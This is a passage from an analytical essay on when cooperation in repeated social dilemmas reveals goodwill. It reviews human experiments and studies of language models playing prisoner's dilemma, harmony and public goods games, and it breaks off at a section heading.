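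Above this threshold, cooperation is poor evidence of goodwill. In a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player should cooperate with a cooperator only if a is at least 2/3. If play is repeated with δ at 3/4 and the partner plays grim trigger, a player should cooperate whenever a is above −4/9. This includes players with a between −4/9 and −1/6, who are too spiteful to contribute in the common-interest game at m = 1.2.

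### Doubts about the partner

The calculation so far assumes that the player knows the partner is willing to cooperate. If the partner might instead defect in every round, the player risks getting S in the first round. Here are the player's expected totals over the whole game when δ is 3/4:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
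| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

These totals have the payoff order of a stag hunt, so repetition has turned the dilemma into a coordination game. A selfish player should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 1/5 chance that its partner plays grim trigger. The game is still not a common-interest game, because always defecting remains the best reply to a partner who always defects, however long the game is likely to last. A player who defects in a long game may therefore be doing so because it expects its partner to defect, rather than out of hostility.

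Economists often ask whether cooperation would still be best if the partner were equally likely to play either strategy. If so, they call it risk dominant. Adding up each strategy's totals against the two kinds of partner gives the condition

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The terms in δP cancel, which leaves (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this is 3/5, and for the public goods game at m = 0.6 it is 4/5. The fraction is Rapoport's K-index, which distinguished poorly between one-shot dilemmas but is what matters here. S appears in this condition but not in the first because only a player who doubts the partner has to worry about being the lone cooperator.

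Both thresholds depend on what the partner would do after a defection. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving than grim trigger. A player can defect against it, regain its cooperation by cooperating once, and defect again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, steady cooperation does at least as well as this alternation only if δ is at least 2/3.

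When partners change from round to round, a player who defects goes unpunished unless later partners hear about it or defection spreads from player to player until it reaches the original defector. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) therefore emphasizes what information players have and how they can reward and punish each other.

### A known last round

If the players know there will be exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperation seems to fail. Nothing follows the tenth round, so a selfish player defects in it. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in the ninth round can affect the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

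In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that cooperation can still arise because each player may be unsure whether the other is selfish. If some people reciprocate cooperation for its own sake, a selfish player can gain by acting like one of them until near the end of the game.

A simplified version shows how little uncertainty this takes. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat with probability r and otherwise always defects. A selfish player could play tit for tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. This earns 32 rather than the 14 from defecting throughout if the partner plays tit for tat, and 9 rather than 10 if the partner always defects. Imitating tit for tat is therefore worthwhile if r is above 1/19, about 5%. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, selfish partners can make the same calculation, so both players may cooperate early on and become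 less likely to do so as the end approaches.

Last-round behaviour is informative because a selfish player has no remaining reason to cooperate, but it can still mislead. A player who overlooks the ending, as a language model may, cooperates out of habit and looks generous. Because the last round is a one-shot dilemma, a player with only mild goodwill may defect and look selfish.

### How closely people follow the thresholds

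Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds with 266 undergraduates at New York University. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. After each round, a computer continued the game with probability δ. Each student played between 23 and 77 of these repeated games, all with the same R and δ, and with a randomly chosen partner for each game.

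The table below gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game, before their partner's behaviour could influence them. The first threshold must be met for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

| R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
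| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

Comparing numbers within a row shows the effect of repetition most clearly, because the payoffs in each round are the same. At R = 40, raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 made cooperation risk-dominant and more than tripled its rate.

The students had to learn this. In the first round of their very first game, 54% cooperated at R = 40 when δ was 1/2 and only 37% when it was 3/4, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The differences between conditions grew with experience:

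| Conditions | Cooperation in games starting in the first 10 rounds of a session | Cooperation in games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation not an equilibrium | 29% | 5.5% |
| Equilibrium, but not risk dominant | 31% | 22% |
| Equilibrium and risk dominant | 47% | 71% |

Even meeting both thresholds didn't guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first. The highest R with the higher δ was the only combination in which all three sessions reached high levels of cooperation.

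The students' expectations probably explain part of this variation. In every condition, students were more likely to open a game with cooperation if their last partner had done so. The difference was 34 percentage points at R = 40 and δ = 3/4. We would expect this from people playing a stag hunt and trying to work out how many others will cooperate.

A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. Where cooperation was risk dominant, 56% cooperated, compared with 16% where it was not. These comparisons are less clean than the one at New York University because the games also differed in their payoffs. The data still confirm that the thresholds are far from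 a complete explanation. In three sets of games that had δ at 7/8 and met both thresholds, first-round cooperation in the seventh game was 86%, 35% and 30%.

People also distinguish between random and fixed endings, at least after some practice. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in randomly ended dilemmas than in fixed-length dilemmas with the same expected length. The survey also cites Embrey and colleagues' analysis of many fixed-length experiments, in which cooperation always dropped close to zero in the last round, a collapse that doesn't occur in randomly ended games.

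### Asking what people would do in the last round

Cooperation may fall at the end of a game because selfish players have nothing left to gain from it, or because conditional cooperators expect their partners to stop. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) devised a way to tell these explanations apart.

In the main condition, 30 pairs at Tilburg University played a repeated dilemma in which one player moved first. Before learning whether a round was the last, each player submitted one choice in case it was and another in case the game continued. The second mover also chose separately for a first mover who cooperated and one who defected, so these choices didn't depend on guesses about the partner's current move. A player who rewards cooperation only when the game continues is cooperating strategically, but one who also does so in the last round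 has another motive.

Cooperation was 48% in choices for continuing rounds and 15% in choices for last rounds. The second movers' choices were distributed as follows:

| Second mover's strategy | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation only if the game continues | 33% |
| Return cooperation in every round, including the last | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Under 5% |
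| Other | 13% |

Purely strategic players made 57% of the second movers' cooperative choices. Their reputation-building influenced first movers, who in continuing rounds cooperated 79% of the time after the second mover had cooperated and 28% after a defection. But reputation-building earned second movers an average of 48.0 points, no more than the 48.1 from defecting throughout.

Reuben and Suetens conclude that most cooperation in repeated games is strategic, but the payoffs they used made strategic cooperation easy to detect and goodwill hard to detect. T, R, P and S were 33, 22, 15 and 10. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium between players known to be selfish only if δ is at least 0.61, and δ was 0.60. In the last round, returning cooperation lowered the second mover's payoff by 11 points and raised the partner's by 12. A player who put a fixed weight a on the partner's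 payoff would do that only if a were above 0.92. Someone who valued the partner's money half as much as their own would have defected, and would have counted as strategic. The 6% who always returned cooperation may therefore be only a small share of the players with some goodwill.

Asking players to choose for a last and a non-last round side by side may have made the drop in cooperation larger. Reuben and Suetens ran two control conditions in which players knew whether the round was the last before choosing. Cooperation fell from 39% to 25% in one and from 42% to 20% in the other, less than the drop from 48% to 15% in the main condition. The differences between conditions weren't significant, but with 30 pairs per condition the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the other hand, everyone played only one repeated game, and more experienced players might have been more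 strategic.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

Another approach is to measure generosity separately. If people cooperate in repeated games out of goodwill, those who give money away in a dictator game should cooperate more.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, had 278 people in Boston play a series of repeated dilemmas and then divide $6 with a stranger. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the condition. The chance of another round was 7/8, and the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Cooperation could be part of an equilibrium in every condition except the one with a benefit of 3, where the only equilibrium was to defect throughout.

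With a benefit of 3, people who gave something in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing. In the other conditions, the estimated difference was 4 points and not significant. When cooperation could be profitable, non-givers were, if anything, slightly less likely than givers to always defect. In a questionnaire, most participants rated earning the most in the long run as a more important reason to cooperate than helping the partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone.

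The pattern makes sense, since generosity should matter most when cooperating isn't already in a person's own interest, but the statistical evidence for it is modest. The difference between the 16-point and 4-point estimates was significant only after Dreber and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics such as age and gender. Participants also played the dictator game last, so their experience in the dilemmas could have affected how much they gave.

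The reversed moves greatly changed the incentives to cooperate. Without them, the equilibrium threshold at a benefit of 3 would have been 2/3 and the risk-dominance threshold 4/5, both below the actual 7/8 chance of another round. Cooperation would then have been risk dominant in the condition where the reversed moves kept it from being an equilibrium. Anyone who adds random errors to a repeated game therefore has to recalculate the incentives.

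To address the problem of order, an experiment at the Kellogg School of Management in 2016 had 168 people play a dictator game both before and after the dilemmas. T, R, P and S were 5, 4, 1 and 0. Everyone played one set of long games, with δ at 7/8, and one set of short games, with δ at 1/8, in one order or the other. The threshold for δ was 1/4, so cooperation could be an equilibrium only in the long games. People who gave in the first dictator game cooperated more than non-givers in the short games but not in the long ones, and the same was true of people who gave in the second. Since the first dictator game came before any of the dilemmas, experience in them can't explain its link with cooperation.

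The Kellogg experiment found no sign of the effect that Peysakhovich and Rand reported, in which experience of cooperation made people more generous. Giving fell from about 25 units out of 100 to about 19, whether the short or the long games came last. But everyone had played both kinds of game by then, so any opposite effects may have cancelled out. Cooperation changed quickly, rising from 18% to 55% when people moved from short games to long ones. When people moved from long games to short ones, it fell from 48% to 40% at first, then declined further.

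Ability may matter more than generosity in long games. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment in which Proto and colleagues grouped people by intelligence test score. When δ was high, the groups behaved alike in the first repeated game, but the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate with experience. This is a single experiment, and the survey finds no robust link between cooperation and intelligence overall. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low cooperation rate in a long game as a sign of selfishness.

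### Paying the partner to cooperate

Players can also change the incentives within a single round. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) tests a scheme in which each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Both see the offers and then choose whether to cooperate. The table shows one of the paper's games, first without payments and then after the row player offers 12 and the column player offers 16. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

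| Game | Row player's action | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | Cooperate | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| | Defect | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |
| Offers of 12 and 16 | Cooperate | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| | Defect | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Without payments, defection is dominant for both players. With these offers, each does best by matching the other, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game. A selfish player should cooperate if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If the row player offered more than 16 and the column player more than 20, cooperation would be dominant for both, and the game would become a common-interest game.

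Charness and colleagues ran three such games with students in California, who played 25 rounds with changing partners. Students cooperated in 11% to 18% of their choices when payments were impossible, and in 43% to 68% when payments were allowed. Cooperation was lowest after offers too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

Students still faced a coordination problem after making adequate offers. When the offers fell in the range where theory predicts mutual cooperation, both players cooperated 54%, 60% and 29% of the time in the three games. They cooperated most often when the two offers were equal, perhaps because equal offers looked fair or were an obvious point of agreement. Players were also more likely to cooperate the more they stood to receive, but the amount they had promised to pay had no detectable effect.

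Payments change what a cooperative choice can reveal about motive. In the game shown above, a row player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 12 so that the partner gains 44, which requires a to be above about 0.27. After the offers of 12 and 16, the same choice gains the row player 4 and the partner 28, so any row player whose a is above −1/7 should cooperate.

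## How language models play across the range of games

Language models can play the same games as people. An experimenter describes the payoffs and any earlier rounds in a prompt, and the model replies with a choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. The models' scores in coordination games barely differed, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the models are all able to play strategically but differ in how willing they are to cooperate.

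However, cooperation is not a dominant strategy in any of the 38 games, so a low score could come from selfishness or spite, and a high score from generosity, habit or a good grasp of repeated play.

### Who played whom

Most of the games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt gave the rules in words, the full history of play and the total number of rounds. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the actions and changed between trials. Affonso took this layout from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a GPT-4-era study that Elif Akata and colleagues first released in 2023. Affonso also cites the study's finding that structured prompting can change how often a model cooperates.

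Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with five trials of each combination. The other nine models, which were more advanced, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. There were 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, including grim trigger, always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random.

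The table shows how often ten of the models cooperated overall, and how often they cooperated right after the opponent cooperated or defected. The last column shows how often the opponents cooperated, calculated from the number of rounds that followed each of the opponent's two moves.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Opponents' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
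| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
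| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

Most of these models reciprocate, so their overall cooperation rates depend partly on their opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 32 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation increases with a model's capacity. But Haiku was one of the sixteen that also played other models, and its opponents cooperated half the time, compared with 72% for Opus's. If both had faced opponents who cooperated half the time and had replied at the rates in the table, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%. This probably overcorrects, because a cooperative model makes reciprocating opponents more cooperative. Still, the choice of opponents could explain much of the gap.

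This objection applies less to the lowest score, since GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even with a cooperator. But its play is not good evidence of skilful selfishness, because always defecting against tit for tat over ten rounds earns less than half as much as cooperating until the last round. A selfish player could discover this by cooperating once or twice.

Affonso also sorts the models into types. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator" because it returns cooperation and occasionally forgives a defection, and the Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders" because they almost never forgive. The reply rates can't establish this difference, because tit for tat and grim trigger both defect in the round after a defection and differ only in what they do once the opponent has gone back to cooperating. GPT-4.1 also falls below the 3% forgiveness cut-off for grudge-holders, but Affonso lists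 it as a strict reciprocator. Llama 3.3 70B behaved most strangely, cooperating more after a defection than after cooperation. This fits no known strategy, and the data don't show whether it results from training.

### What the cooperation score includes

The headline rates are averages over ten games, and not all of them are social dilemmas. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 0, while two cooperators get 3 each, so defecting against a cooperator raises the pair's total from 6 to 7. In the commons game, players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Up to that limit, each player receives what it harvests, so restraint lowers the total. In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go, and neither choice is clearly the cooperative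 one. Including these games is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points, though it could not produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso compares the models with people, who cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The two aren't comparable because the models played ten rounds with the same opponent, often one that reciprocated, which gives even a selfish player reason to cooperate. Even their first-round choices aren't comparable, because nine more rounds followed. A suitable baseline would come from people playing the same ten-round games against the same fixed strategies.

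### Changes between versions

Cooperation varied greatly between versions of the same developer's models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. All six were among the sixteen models that faced both fixed strategies and other models, so differences in opponents are unlikely to explain such large changes.

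Affonso emphasizes a 33-fold fall in cooperation between OpenAI models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation falls eightfold. Defection rises from about 50% to 94%, so someone who made that upgrade would see about twice as many defections, not the 33 times as many that Affonso claims.

Cooperation shows no steady trend across the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With changes this large between versions, one model's cooperation rate is a poor predictor of its successor's. Affonso calls the developer's identity the dominant predictor of cooperation, but OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing that a model comes from OpenAI does little to predict how it will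 play. The clearest pattern is at Anthropic, whose four most advanced models in the study all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time.

### Why coordination scores agree

The coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. In most of these games nearly any motive leads to the same choice, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the models have something in common beneath their differences in cooperation.

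One of the stag hunts in the study has R, T, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 0. A player who expects its partner to hunt the stag should do the same if its a is above −1/4, and a player who expects its partner to hunt hares should hunt the stag only if its a is above 2. A player whose a is between those values should do what it expects its partner to do, whether it is mildly spiteful or cares more about its partner than about itself. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore have very different dispositions and still earn the same score.

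The score is also a blunt measure, because it counts how often the two players made the same choice. Two hare hunters score as high as two stag hunters, although they earn half as much. The score also includes matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins when the choices match and the other wins when they differ. The agreement between models may mean that they are about equally good at predicting simple opponents. It can't show that they share a disposition, because different dispositions have little chance to appear in these games.

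### The last round

The last of the ten rounds is more revealing, since a selfish player has no later cooperation to protect.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
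| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaves like the selfish player in the model by Kreps and colleagues, who cooperates to build a reputation and then defects at the end. GPT-4.1 does almost the same. Both could still give some weight to the other player's payoff, because cooperating with a cooperator in the last round of the standard dilemma requires that weight, a, to be above 2/3.

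One of the public goods games could provide a stricter test, but its listed return conflicts with its written rules. Affonso lists four players and a return of 0.8, so a contributor would lose 0.2 on each token while the other three gained 2.4 between them. A player whose a is above 1/12 should then contribute, and withholding in the last round would suggest almost no concern for the others. The written rules instead multiply the contributions by 0.8 and then divide them equally. Taken literally, that returns only 0.2 per token to each player, so the group gets back less than it puts in.

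The Claude models are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for them, something they pursue for its own sake, but grants that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. However, a player can decide to defect in round 10 without backward induction. It only has to notice that the round is the last, which the prompt makes clear, and that defecting has a higher payoff.

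Claude Opus 4.6 may have treated round 10 like any other. Its rates of 55.6% and 56.9% correspond to 40 and 41 games out of 72. At the reply rates in the first table, it would have cooperated 57% of the time in round 10 if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. A player that valued cooperation would play this way, but so would one that had learned to reciprocate and ignored the ending.

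If Opus was following a value, that value was closer to fairness or reciprocity than to altruism. A fixed concern for the opponent's payoff would make a player more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator in the standard dilemma. Opus did the opposite, cooperating 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. These rates cover all rounds, though, and some of the reciprocity before round 10 may have been strategic, so rates for round 10 alone would be better evidence.

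Affonso also notes that the Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit when explaining their choices, even in the last round. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it chose an action, and these explanations are ambiguous. In an example from round 7, Claude Opus 4.6 explains that it is cooperating after a defection because cooperation benefits both players "in the long run". That is a strategic reason, and it no longer applies in round 10, the last round. The example is also unusual, because Opus rarely forgave defections.

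The same 38 games include two centipede games, in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. By backward induction, the first player should end the game immediately. If Opus ends these games early but still cooperates in the last round of a dilemma, an inability to reason about endings is a less likely explanation for that cooperation.

### A failure that a dilemma would hide

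Some models cooperate at a moderate rate for reasons unrelated to the other player. Lorè and colleagues tested four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Copies of the same model played the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, stag hunt and harmony in pairs for ten rounds, and were not told how many rounds there would be. In half the pairs, the players exchanged a one-sentence message before each choice.

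| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma, without messages | With messages | Cooperation in harmony, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% | 50% | 94% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% | 53% | 85% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% | 93% | 94% |

In 591 of 600 harmony pairs without messages, both Qwen players switched actions every round. In 434 of those pairs they switched together, from both cooperating to both defecting and back. In the other 157, one cooperated while the other defected, and they swapped every round. The Qwen players averaged 2.4 points per round in this game, when steady cooperation would have given them 5.

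Lorè and colleagues suggest that the model may switch because it avoids repeating the last action it wrote, which would be a quirk of how it produces text. No ordinary motive explains the switching, because even a pure rival would cooperate in this version of harmony. Random choice doesn't explain it either, because a player who tossed a coin would switch only half the time. Lorè and colleagues did not test their suggestion, though they could have done so by presenting the earlier rounds in other ways.

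In a prisoner's dilemma the same failure would be easy to miss. Qwen's 44% looks like partial cooperation and is close to the 37% average for people in one-shot games. Even its alternation could seem sensible there. Two tit-for-tat players who start with different moves alternate for the rest of the game, and each averages 2.5 points per round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Only a game in which cooperation is dominant shows that the model is mishandling the task. Affonso used no such game, so some of the middling scores in that study could have a similar cause, particularly among the smaller models.

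Gemma and Falcon did better. Gemma failed to cooperate only 7% of the time in harmony, so mistakes at that rate can't explain why it cooperated 72% of the time in the dilemma. Goodwill could explain it, but so could self-interest, because cooperating can benefit a player when the players don't know which round is the last. The cooperative action was also labeled A in every game, so a preference for that letter would have raised the cooperation rates.

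### What messages changed

Messages almost eliminated Qwen's alternation. In harmony, the share of rounds in which a player switched fell from 99.8% to 9.3%, and the average payoff rose to 4.7. But cooperation rose by about as much in the prisoner's dilemma, where it reached 91%, only 4 points below harmony. Even with messages, Qwen still barely distinguished between a game that rewards cooperation in a single round and one that rewards defection.

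To find out what in the messages had this effect, Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions, changing only the latest message. The partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant statements, beginning with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7 points when the prompt presented them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8 points when presented as the partner's message. Qwen was therefore responding partly to what its partner said and partly to the presence of extra text.

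In the replay, the latest message made almost no difference to Granite's switching, although messages had cut it by 74 points in actual play. Earlier messages, including the model's own, may account for most of that reduction. Messages increased switching in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and scenario, all in scenarios about social life or teamwork. These are small models, and larger ones may not alternate at all, but including a harmony game is an easy way to check.

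### Reasoning models and the public good

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, might make fewer mistakes of this kind and be better at spotting when cooperation isn't in their interest. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a public goods game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In one of the groups, members could then pay to reward or punish each other.

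| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
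| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can undermine cooperation. The reasoning models contributed much less than the others, but they all came from OpenAI, while the others came from three developers, so something else in OpenAI's training could be responsible. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, though the highest setting had only one run.

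In Affonso's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its standard model, V3 (36.6% and 31.0%). If reasoning generally made models less cooperative, we would expect a clearer drop in these pairs.

The contributions in the public goods game are also hard to read as goodwill. If all seven players are in one group, each token returns 0.23 to its contributor, so a player who contributes 20 tokens loses about 15. Each punishment token takes 3 from its target, so a selfish player should contribute all 20 if it expects that to spare it at least six punishment tokens. Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 chose the group with sanctions at least 97% of the time. They hardly ever punished, but a player might still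 contribute to avoid the risk of punishment or in the hope of rewards.

The return also depends on how many players join a group. It is 0.8 in a group of two, and a player alone in a group gains 0.6 on every token it contributes. When a model splits between the groups, as o1-mini did, its averages therefore combine games with quite different incentives.

Another possibility is that Llama was acting selfishly but misread the game. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, contributing lowers a player's own payoff unless rewards or others' later contributions make up the loss. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present the explanation as an example of concern for the collective, but a selfish player who made this mistake could equally have written it.

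Changing the multiplier should help settle the question. In a group of seven, contributing is justified at a multiplier of 1.2 if a player gives each other player's payoff a weight of at least 0.81 relative to its own. At 2.5, the required weight falls to 0.30. Llama contributed 94% of its tokens at both multipliers. Very strong altruism, a habit of contributing, or a belief that contributing always earns the player more would each produce this result. The contributions of o1-mini fell from 20% to 7%, although at the higher multiplier a contributor loses less and the others gain more. These were single runs, so the fall may be chance, but it gives no sign that a better return could bring out concern for the group.

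Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in this study, but it cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's. The games differ in group size and in whether players can reward each other, among other things. Someone who had seen only one study would have badly misjudged the model's behavior in the other.

### Telling a model to be selfish

The models in these studies were not told how much to care for others. *When Numbers Start Talking*, by contrast, prompted GPT-4o with either a cooperative or a selfish personality and had pairs play the four games for one round or for ten. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it tended to play as game theory predicts, unlike the Claude and Mistral models they tried first.

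Harmony is again the most informative game. Whether we read the study's numbers as gains or as penalties, one action is dominant and gives both players their best outcome, so a selfish player should choose it. Cooperation was high when the game lasted one round, but two selfish players cooperated less in the last of ten rounds, especially when they could talk to each other. GPT-4o was therefore not simply maximizing its own payoff. It may have taken "selfish" to mean competitive, since a lone cooperator does worse than its partner in this version of harmony, or as a cue to choose whatever looked uncooperative.

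In mixed and selfish pairs, cooperation was generally lower in the last of ten rounds than in a single-round game, although the incentives are the same. Earlier rounds evidently still affected players' choices, so a last-round choice can't substitute for a one-shot choice.

When the prompt gave both players a cooperative personality, on the other hand, they cooperated fully in the last round of all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, even though it also told them how many rounds there would be. That personality was enough to produce more last-round cooperation than Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Affonso's prompts assigned no personality, so Claude's cooperation must come from its training, but training can teach a model a rule about how to behave as easily as a concern for what the other player receives.

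## AI agents when helping costs nothing

In a public goods game with a return of exactly 1, a self-interested player has no reason to contribute or to withhold. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put language models in a similar position. Ten copies of a model worked for an imaginary company, and each held information that the others needed. The sender neither lost nor gained anything by sending it, and the prompt told every agent to maximize the company's total revenue. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 78.9% as many tasks as ideal play would, and OpenAI's o3 completed 16.9%.

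### How the game works

The ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four pieces drawn at random. Once an agent has all four, it can submit the task to add $10,000 to its own revenue and receive a new task.

Each game lasts 20 rounds. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds each piece. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. It can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from any task that uses it and leaves the sender's revenue unchanged.

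In ideal play, each agent requests every piece it is missing, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can use pieces requested in one round to submit a task in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, or 200 for the whole group. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, because once the information has spread, agents already hold some of what they need for later tasks. This average is the ceiling for judging the models.

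### The instructed goal and the agent's own payoff

An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so a selfish agent is indifferent between sending a piece and withholding it. The threshold for *a* is zero, so any goodwill is enough reason to send. An agent with no goodwill should still send if it follows the instruction, because sharing can only help total revenue. Yadav and colleagues call the difference between the goal in the prompt and the agent's own payoff the "instruction–utility gap".

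The prompt contains no instruction for agents to care about their own revenue. Individual earnings appear only on a "Revenue Board", which lists all ten agents and marks the viewing agent's own line. If the agents adopt the goal they are given, they all have the same aim, which makes this a game of pure common interest in Schelling's sense.

However, a selfish agent is indifferent to sharing only when each piece is considered alone. The agents remember earlier rounds, so if others share only in return for something, a selfish agent has a reason to keep pieces back for trading, or to share early and earn goodwill. In a sample mid-game context in the appendix, one agent answers a request with "What can you offer in exchange?" Cooperation in this game is strategically trivial, as Yadav and colleagues describe it, only for agents that pursue the group's goal and expect the others to do the same.

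### Separating willingness from competence

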